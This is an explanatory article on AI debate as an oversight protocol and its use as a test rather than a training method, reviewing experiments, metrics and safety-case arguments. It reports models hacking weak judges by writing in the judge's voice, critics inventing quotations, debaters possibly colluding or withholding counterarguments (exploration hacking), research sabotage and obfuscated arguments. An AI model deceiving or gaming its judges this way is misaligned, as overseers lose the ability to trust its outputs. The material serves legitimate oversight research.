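# Debate between AI models as a test rather than a training method

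## What is a debate between models, and how can it serve as a test?

In AI research, a debate is a protocol in which two models argue for opposing positions on a question and a judge decides between them. The debaters are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the judge is a person or a weaker model that could not settle the question alone. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Researchers proposed debate as a training method, but it can also serve as a test, providing a verdict on an answer or a measure of the models that argued.

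### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a weakness in training models on human judgement. A person can reward a good answer only if they can recognise one, and on a hard enough task they will miss the flaw in a bad answer. The paper proposes rewarding a second model for pointing out the flaw.

In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, in which copies of a model debate each other repeatedly and training shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards whatever wins the judge's verdict.

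Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply brings up a fact the judge had not thought of, and the judge never has to compare every destination in the world. The exchange follows one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues compare it to a game of Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still learn something about them by watching two strong players finish the game.

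All this depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an open empirical question. If it holds, they hope that training will settle into an honest equilibrium, in which the true answer wins and neither debater can gain by changing strategy. Their proofs concern idealised players who always find the best move, and their one experiment used images of handwritten digits instead of language.

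Irving and colleagues write that once training is over, the model can simply give its answer, with no need to run the debate. Using debate as a test instead means running the debate without that training.

### One debate, part by part

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One question was who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and goes on a hike with him. In answer A, they prospect, find no trace of radioactivity and have lunch. In answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

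The experimenters assigned the sides, so one debater had to defend a falsehood regardless of what it would have answered if asked. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, and each could see only what the other had written in earlier rounds.

The debater for A opened by quoting Eddie's remark that there must be uranium nearby and his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches and go home. The debater for B quoted a long explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive, and said it came from the hike. In the second round, the debater for A objected that the explanation comes later, at dinner, when Teena's mother asks Eddie what a radioisotope is. The debater for B, who had not yet seen this objection, offered another of Eddie's explanations as though it too came from the hike. In the third round, having seen the objection, the debater for B fell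 back on the claim that Teena keeps learning throughout the story. The human judge concluded that the hike was for prospecting and the talk of isotopes belonged to the dinner, and chose A with 85% confidence, which was the correct answer.

The judge could rely on the quotations because a program compares each one with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. The judge is instructed to trust only verified passages. The check shows only that the words occur in the story, so a debater can still place a real passage in the wrong scene, and the opponent then has to object. Khan and colleagues chose this transcript as a good example. They also printed a failure, in which the debater with the true answer picked a poor quotation, kept repeating it and lost.

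Other experiments use different formats. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used both human and model debaters. They wrote opening statements simultaneously and then took turns, which let the second speaker reply to what the first had just argued. The judge asked questions, decided when to stop and gave the verdict as a probability for each answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared simultaneous debate with turn-taking and found no significant difference in the judges' accuracy. It also studied open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given if asked directly and the opponent argues for the other answer.

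### What a debate has to beat

A correct verdict alone is weak evidence that debate helps. The judge may have known the answer already, or might have done just as well with a single adviser.

In consultancy, which is compared with debate, a single model argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. Michael and colleagues introduced it, with a coin flip deciding whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one. The judge may question the consultant, whose word limit is twice a debater's so that the judge reads about as much as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method teaches the model to give answers that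 sound right.

Kenton and colleagues concede that the coin flip makes consultancy rather easy to beat, because it forces the consultant to mislead the judge half the time. Open consultancy is a fairer version, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would give.

Direct answering, in which the judge answers the question without help from other models, is a stricter comparison than consultancy. On reading tasks, the judge can be tested without the story, to measure how well it can guess, or with the whole story, to estimate roughly the best accuracy a debate could achieve. If a debate leaves the judge no more accurate than answering alone, it hasn't helped, even if it does much better than consultancy.

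*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses another form, proposer-critic debate. A proposer model gives an answer and defends it, and a critic model assesses the answer and may agree with it. The judge then accepts or rejects that answer, whereas the judge in the Teena debate had to choose between two. Proposer-critic debate can be compared directly with open consultancy because the two protocols differ only in the critic's presence, so any gain in accuracy comes from the critic. The paper also includes a baseline in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no arguments.

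### Three uses of the same transcript

Suppose a debate has ended and the judge has named a winner. What happens next depends on what the experimenter wants.

The verdict can be used as a training reward, as in the original proposal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a recent case in which a weaker judge with frozen weights supplies the rewards for a stronger model. Much of the research on scalable oversight has this purpose, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes.

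An experimenter can instead treat the verdict as information about whether the answer is right. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. mostly do this. Their main experiments are inference-only, meaning that they don't use the verdicts to update the models' weights. They measure success by the judge's accuracy.

The experimenter can also treat the result as a score for the debaters. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, Cao and Zhao (2025) took 50 questions from an existing benchmark and had eleven models debate them in pairs. One model defended the official answer. The other was told that the official answer was wrong and had to invent and defend an alternative. A judge that was not told which answer was official picked the winner, and the models then swapped roles. The models were ranked by their total wins.

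A debate that is not used for training can test an answer or a debater, and it can do one without the other. When two copies of one model debate, the judge's accuracy is informative, but the tally of wins cannot be used to rank models. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024) ranks models by debates on topics such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Those debates produce winners, but there is no answer key for checking the verdicts. Cao and Zhao's tournament has an answer key, but one debater is given the correct answer at the start, so the experimenter learns nothing new about the questions from the verdicts.

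### Testing the test

It makes sense to test the protocol on questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not before relying on its verdicts about open questions. The usual design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts supervise the model through some protocol, and the experimenter checks whether they reach the experts' level. Michael (2024) argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if a protocol lifts non-experts to expert level, that is some evidence that it could lift experts beyond their own level. In practice, most studies use a dataset's answer key instead of experts.

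The science-fiction stories suit this design well. Their questions come from the harder part of QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Most readers given 45 seconds failed these questions, while every reader with unlimited time succeeded. The plots are invented, so general knowledge is of little use. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with a probability between 45% and 55%, so nearly everything they ended up believing came from the debate itself. Sandwiching is limited to questions that somebody can already answer, so applying the result to questions that nobody can answer is an extrapolation.

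Researchers can put a judge at a disadvantage in two ways. In an information gap, the debaters hold facts that the judge cannot see, such as the text of a story. In an ability gap, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less skilled. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post on the original proposal, openly used an information gap as a stand-in for an ability gap, because models at the time could not argue in natural language.

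Hiding a story from the judge is an imperfect substitute for a gap in ability, so results from hidden-story debates should not be treated as results about ability. When the story is hidden, any well-chosen quotation helps the judge, so part of a debate's benefit may come simply from giving the judge evidence. Elasky and colleagues suspect this happened in the earlier reading experiments. When the judge already has all the material, a debate can help only by making the reasoning easier to check, and an exact-match quotation tool doesn't help with that. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the debating model solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%, though both saw the same grids. Kenton and colleagues expect people to face gaps of this kind, across many skills at once, when they supervise systems more capable than themselves.

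### The measures

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can mislead when the judge's task is to accept or reject a proposed answer. Two rates describe such a judge better: the true acceptance rate, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts.

When Kenton and colleagues let a model choose its answer on reading tasks, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions. A judge who accepted every answer would be 88% accurate but useless, because they would accept all the wrong answers as well as all the correct ones. A judge who accepted 85% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones would have an accuracy of 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.70, or about 83%. That is lower, but this judge's acceptance would be evidence that an answer is correct.

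For debaters the basic measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues have the debaters swap sides and take the average. To compare many debaters at once they compute an Elo rating, a skill score borrowed from chess, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one side wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) describes what such a rating captures as an underlying ability to win under a judge's evaluation. If debaters A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, then:

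```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B - E_A)/400))
```

A model with a 100-point lead over its opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(-100/400)), or about 64%, of their debates. Only the gap between the ratings matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. The 400 is a convention, and Kenton and colleagues use 500 instead, which lowers the expected win rate for the same lead to about 61%. Ratings from the two studies therefore aren't directly comparable.

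Khan and colleagues also rate each model twice, once for debates in which it holds the true answer and once for debates in which it holds the false one. The gap between the two ratings can be converted into a predicted accuracy for the judge. If a model's rating is 100 points higher when it holds the true answer, the formula predicts that in a debate between two copies of that model, the judge will pick the true answer 64% of the time. Khan and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's overall rating and the judge's accuracy, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker link in the same direction. A higher overall rating doesn't guarantee a more accurate judge, because a model could in principle beat every rival and still win as often with the false answer as with the true one.

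## What changes when no model is trained on the verdict?

The 2018 proposal combines a theorem about perfect debaters with a plan to train debaters that come close to perfect. A tester who skips the training doesn't have to make it work, but loses most of the theorem's benefit.

### Perfect debaters and real ones

Irving and colleagues stated their main result in terms of complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Their judge can do only quick checks, where the work grows moderately with the length of the question. If both debaters play optimally, this judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

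One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game of limited length. With ten options per turn and twenty turns, there are 10^20 possible games, far too many for a judge to go through. In a debate, the debater who claims a forced win picks the first player's moves, the opponent picks the replies, and the judge looks only at the final position. If the claim is true and both debaters play perfectly, the debater who made the claim wins.

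*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, strengthened the result by adding cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent that was saved earlier in the debate and doesn't know what happened afterwards. This extends the theorem to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions have exponentially long proofs. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For realistic debaters, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, concludes that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the computing power to verify.

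Training is supposed to bring real models close to optimal play. Kenton and colleagues say the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training. A flat win rate in self-play doesn't establish convergence, because both sides may still be changing their strategies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore matched versions of one debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. One side kept improving for about the first 40% of training and the other for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and their strategies didn't seem to cycle. This suggests that training had settled, though possibly short of optimal play.

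A tester who uses two off-the-shelf models has no reason to think they are at an equilibrium, honest or otherwise. The tester can still measure how often the verdicts are right on questions with known answers, because that measurement doesn't depend on equilibrium.

### The four claims of a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what would have to be true for debate training to make a model safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch, written at the UK AI Security Institute, concerns a model that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The argument has four main claims, and they concede that current techniques cannot support it strongly.

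The claim about training is that it has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do noticeably better with any other policy. It isn't enough for training to level off, because it might have done so at a local optimum. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies because success would reinforce them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it. They have some ideas for ruling this out but no robust method, and they call the lack of one a major gap.

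A test doesn't need this claim, because there is no training for a model to steer, but it does need debaters to raise the counterargument. If a debater holds back the one objection that would expose a wrong answer, for whatever reason, the verdict is less reliable. The tester therefore faces the problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The debaters might also collude. In a post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team argues that models which are already somewhat misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. The team would rather train models for debate first and only then use debates to catch bad behaviour.

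The claim about the game is that a model in equilibrium answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases. Nobody can check this directly on questions beyond human ability, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and has a judge rule on each branch. Debate must give nearly the same answers as this procedure, and those answers must be mostly true. Both conditions also matter for a test. A bias shared by the judges affects every branch. If a debater uses a word in different senses in different branches, judges who see only the ends of the branches may miss it.

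Judge error is a bigger problem for a test than for training. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, because random ones should average out over training. A model can learn the right thing from thousands of verdicts even if many of them are noise. But random errors also matter to someone who relies on a single verdict.

The deployment claim is that the model's error rate won't drift while it is in use. In the sketch, debates and training continue throughout deployment to prevent that drift. A tester who wants a verdict on one answer doesn't need this claim, because the debate examined that answer. The claim is needed if the tester wants to draw conclusions about answers the model will give next month, because without further training nothing corrects the model if its behaviour changes.

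The remaining claim is that the setting can tolerate a few errors. In the sketch, the model works in an offline datacentre that the developers reset after each run, so sabotage would take many bad actions within a single run. A tester has to ask whether the decision that depends on the verdict can also tolerate a few errors. The sketch includes one such decision, though it involves a trained model. A "checker" debates each finished research paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if every debate finds it true.

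Suppose one debate passes a false paper 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, five debates in a row will all pass it 0.3^5, or about 0.2%, of the time. But if the judge has a blind spot for the paper's flaw, all five debates will pass it, and repeating the debate doesn't help. Requiring a paper to pass all five debates also rejects more true papers. If each debate independently passes a true paper 90% of the time, only 59% of true papers will pass all five.

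### What training does to a judge

Two sets of training runs from 2026 show the pressure that using debate only as a test is meant to avoid. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems by training on verdicts from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The experimenters kept the correct answers out of training and used them only to see what the judge was rewarding.

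In the baseline, which had no debate, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in its favour. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward kept rising. This is judge hacking, in which the model wins verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The model had learned to insert commentary in the voice of the judge or of a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

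The debate version added a critic, which was the same model under a different prompt and earned whatever share of the votes the proposer lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the gap between those two. The gain is small in absolute terms, but the experimenters care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

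The experimenters had to restrict the critic to get this result. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its replies grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long replies, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic began using bold type and capital letters and demanding that the judge reject the solution. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode that instruction. When the experimenters weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and easily swayed the judge.

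*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which judge hacking got worse during training. Their critics learned to write harsh, spurious critiques, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy still rose. The two studies aren't a clean comparison, since Wells and colleagues used smaller models and problems that their proposer had largely mastered at the start.

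A dishonest critic may be acceptable in training. The Google DeepMind team keeps only the proposer's first answer when it deploys the model, and its post on the experiment compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. A judge who rejects most correct answers can still teach a proposer to answer better, as long as the judge is somewhat more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. In a test, the tester wants the verdict itself, and a rejection from such a judge is weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

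Debate used only as a test has an advantage, because its debaters haven't spent thousands of steps learning the weaknesses of one particular judge. But training can also correct bad behaviour. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a further experiment in which the prompt told the proposer to give wrong answers. The proposer obeyed at first, but by late in training it had abandoned the instruction and was solving the problems. A test doesn't correct the debaters this way, so they keep whatever dispositions their prompts and earlier training gave them.

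### How the pressure comes back

A developer can put optimisation pressure on a judge without changing any weights. The simplest way is best-of-N, where the developer draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Suppose 2% of a model's wrong solutions contain something that reliably fools the judge. Among twenty wrong solutions, the chance that at least one fools the judge is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and best-of-N will tend to select it.

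Arcadia Alignment, a research group, measured this effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and weaker open models as judges. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the same selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so selecting by a judge's verdicts doesn't always do harm. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on the programming problems and on a set of formal proofs. Also selecting the critic's best attacks made no significant difference, which suggests that an ordinary prompted critic provides most of the protection. The main comparison covered only 28 questions, and the judges gave their scores as a single token, without reasoning first. Arcadia Alignment ran the experiment as an inexpensive stand-in for training, but the risk it found applies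 directly to anyone who selects debate outputs by the judge's score.

Choosing a prompt can have a similar effect to training on the verdict. If a tester tries thirty prompts for a debater and keeps the one that wins most often, the choice favours whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true. It is safer to choose the prompt that makes the judge most accurate on questions with known answers. The chosen prompt still needs to be tested on new questions, because it may only work well on the ones used to choose it.

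The pressure can also build up slowly when a developer uses the same debate test to decide whether each new model is fit for release. Suppose a faulty model has a 10% chance of passing, and after each failure the developer makes changes that leave the fault in place and tries again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. The developer has then selected for passing the test without training any model on the verdict.

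A model may even have practice in fooling judges before its first test. In its post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team expects current AI systems to supply the rewards for training the next generation. It also suspects that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it, unless something in the training prevents this. If the judge in a later test resembles the one used in training, the same tricks may work on it. The training runs on a single frozen judge don't show how well such tricks carry over.

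A single debate puts hardly any optimization pressure on the judge if the models have never encountered a similar judge, produce only one output per turn, and get no retries. Relaxing any of these conditions increases the pressure.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

Some failures of debate don't come from training pressure. In experiments that Barnes and colleagues ran at OpenAI in 2019, people debated physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The debater defending the wrong answer often dodged questions and steered the exchange away from weak points. In response, the researchers narrowed the debate to one disputed claim each round and added cross-examination, which makes it harder for debaters to change the meaning of a statement later.

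They then ran into obfuscated arguments, a problem that these rules could not fix. An obfuscated argument is a long argument that contains an error neither debater can locate. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion in 100 steps, all of which have to hold. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. Checking ten different steps gives a 10% chance, and a 90% chance takes 90 checks, which is most of the work the debate was supposed to save. The judge learns very little from a check that finds nothing. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one bad step, one such check should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%.

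The judge also can't just side with the debater who says there is a mistake, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but no known practical method can find them. A dishonest debater can claim there are no prime factors below some point and none above it. One of the two claims is false, but the opponent can't say which without coming close to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that rest on a search nobody can carry out, but they found the arguments about physics harder to tell from honest ones.

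A debater can build such arguments with a general procedure. It picks a subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that would be true about half the time if the main answer were wrong. It then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

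The debaters in these experiments were people, not models trained on verdicts, so leaving out training doesn't remove the problem. Leaving it out may make the problem rarer, since training would reward a model for discovering how to make obfuscated arguments. It is less clear how often language models produce such arguments unprompted, and Buhl and colleagues list this among the questions that still need experiments.

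Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find a single mistake, or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong. If the conclusion in the example failed only when at least 30 of the 100 steps were wrong, a judge who checked ten steps at random would find a bad one about 98% of the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of robust arguments. In the older protocol, an opponent who cannot find the mistake loses. In the new one, a model called the prover breaks the argument into subclaims, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last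 round, human judgement replaces the estimates. The further off the estimate was, the more the prover earns, provided the prover got the direction right.

In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't locate the bad step either, so it will nearly always pick a true one. On a true step, an estimate of 99% is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little from the obfuscated argument, and the estimator doesn't have to find the mistake.

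The mathematical guarantee depends on several conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion it raises. The number of subclaims per round, q, must also be small, because the amount of computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so a debate would have to split a 100-step argument into a few pieces at a time.

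The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ:

```
If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong,
the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.
```

One example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. Overturning that majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100, because a single error placed at random has only a 1% chance of falling on any given step but always ruins the conclusion. The protocol saves work over checking the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q, which isn't true of such a chain.

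An honest prover that has only unstable arguments will lose even if its answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and it is safer to reject both. Three of the paper's authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version and fixed it by redefining stability.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to a test of off-the-shelf models. If it did, an acceptance would mean more than a rejection. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, and it is only that for every prover there is some estimator, with not much more computing power, that can compete with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct that estimator by playing the prover against itself repeatedly, and their result about correct answers holds at an equilibrium where the estimator has adapted to the prover. An ordinary model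 that a tester asks for probabilities may be a much worse estimator. The format might still help in a test, but experiments would have to show that it does.

### Honesty that pays and verdicts that are right

Training and testing also call for different measures of success. For training, what matters is whether a model earns more by telling the truth than by lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this with the agent score difference:

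```
agent score difference = log(p_true) - log(p_false)
```

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that one. The two needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, then ln p_true − ln p_false is about 0.29. The difference is positive, so the training signal rewards honesty.

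The same judge would be useless in a test. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the model argues for the true or the false answer. The judge gives more than half of the probability to whichever answer the model argues for, so the verdict is right only when the model argues for the true one, which is half the time.

A protocol can also make the judge accurate without rewarding honesty. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine one in which the model picks its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on over 90% of a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, so the judge would be just as accurate. The agent score difference would be zero, because a lie would score as well as the truth. This protocol fails as a test too, since its false acceptance rate is 100%.

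In a simultaneous debate between two identical debaters, the two measures agree. The judge reads the same transcript whichever debater is being scored, so p_false is 1 − p_true, and a judge who leans towards the truth also rewards honesty. In a small trial with 100 questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that debate had the largest agent score difference of the protocols they tried. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without help.

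Most debate experiments have involved no training, even when the researchers were interested in training. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls across nine sets of questions, and used the judges' accuracy as a proxy for how useful debate would be as a training signal. They state that this is not direct evidence about training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* supports that caveat, because it found that the main benefit of debate appeared only as training went on. A disappointing result without training therefore doesn't show that training with debate would fail, but it is direct evidence about using debate as a test with similar models and questions.

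## How accurate are the verdicts when the debaters were not trained to debate?

Accuracy has varied widely across the inference-only experiments. People who read debates about a story they couldn't see picked the right answer 88% of the time, while small models that read debates about expert-level exam questions were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing between the two answers. The biggest difference between the experiments is that the judge lacked access to a text in the early ones, and lacked skill or background knowledge in most of the later ones.

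### Debates about a hidden text

In the first experiments on QuALITY, the dataset behind the Teena debate, Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write arguments for the right and the wrong answer and had other people judge them. They tried debates of one turn and then of two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither improved the judges' accuracy significantly.

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, in debates that lasted as long as the judge wanted. When the debaters were people, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped. The task was the same, so presumably GPT-4 argued too badly for the judges to learn much from it.

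Khan and colleagues then found that debate between models could make judges more accurate. They used GPT-4-Turbo on both sides without training it to debate, but they drew 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a scoring model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates, 78% of consultancies, and 60% of cases where they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time in the same conditions. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one with the text.

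The human judges' confidence also tracked their accuracy fairly well. When Khan and colleagues discarded every verdict with a confidence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct. A tester can likewise discard low-confidence verdicts. Judges most often reached a wrong verdict because the debater with the true answer argued its case weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

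Kenton and colleagues repeated the hidden-text design on three tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. The tasks used QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions for which the debaters received an expert's explanation of the answer. Debate beat consultancy, and three of the four judge models also did better after a debate than on their own. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did no better.

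### Why hiding the text flatters debate

All four of those judges did best when they read the article themselves. A tester who can give the judge the text should do so, and a debate is useful in that case only if it adds something to the text.

It isn't clear that the arguments in these debates helped the judges much. Kenton and colleagues point to two findings in Khan and colleagues' data that suggest the judges' accuracy came mostly from the quotations. Judges who saw only the quotations were more accurate than judges who also saw the arguments. Extra rounds also didn't improve accuracy. Debaters who write simultaneously can't answer each other until the second round, so later rounds should have helped if rebuttals exposed the false answers.

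Hiding the story from the judge also makes consultancy look worse. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer quotes only the passages that support that answer, and the judge has no way to see the rest. In a debate, the opponent will quote the passages that such a consultant leaves out.

The 88% is therefore good evidence that two opposed models will find the relevant passages for a judge, but weaker evidence that the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without a tool to verify quotations, the debater with the false answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is true, and the judge would have no way to find out.

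### When the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on six tasks with no hidden text: general exam questions, common misconceptions, formal logic, grade-school mathematics, the GPQA questions without the explanation, and college questions with images. Each of the study's nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro again argued both sides.

On the five text-only tasks debate again led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

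- Gemma 7B did better alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037, meaning that a difference this large would arise about 4% of the time if debate had no effect).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse after a debate.

One significant gain among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate had no effect on any of them and the four comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. Even for the two judges in between, they conclude that debate helped little or not at all.

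To see why Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged some debates, the researchers read 24 of them. Half were about logic puzzles, which supply statements such as "Fae is a cat" and ask whether a conclusion follows. In 11 of these 12 debates the judge made a logical error, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the false answer chose a reading that suited its case.

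Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges had too little training in judging. Developers tune models to answer questions directly and rarely to weigh two opposed arguments, so some fine-tuning on judging might help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict tended to make them less accurate.

The results look better for debate when the model chooses which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their acceptance was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges rejected far more of the wrong answers and slightly more of the right ones. Overall accuracy reflects little of this benefit because the model chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions, which left few wrong answers to reject.

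### Proposer-critic debate on code and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues measured that benefit directly, in debates where the critic could agree with the proposer. They used the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 976 competitive programming problems with hidden test cases for checking solutions. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

Their measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct answers and how well it handles wrong ones:

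```
F1(accept) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)
F1(reject) = 2·TN / (2·TN + FP + FN)
macro-F1   = (F1(accept) + F1(reject)) / 2

TP = correct answers accepted    FN = correct answers rejected
TN = wrong answers rejected      FP = wrong answers accepted
```

If the model again answers 88% of questions correctly, a judge who accepts every answer has an F1 of 0.94 for acceptances and 0 for rejections, for a macro-F1 of 0.47. The judge who accepts 85% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones has an F1 of 0.90 for acceptances and 0.50 for rejections, for a macro-F1 of 0.70. The second judge is less accurate (83% against 88%) but rightly gets a much higher macro-F1.

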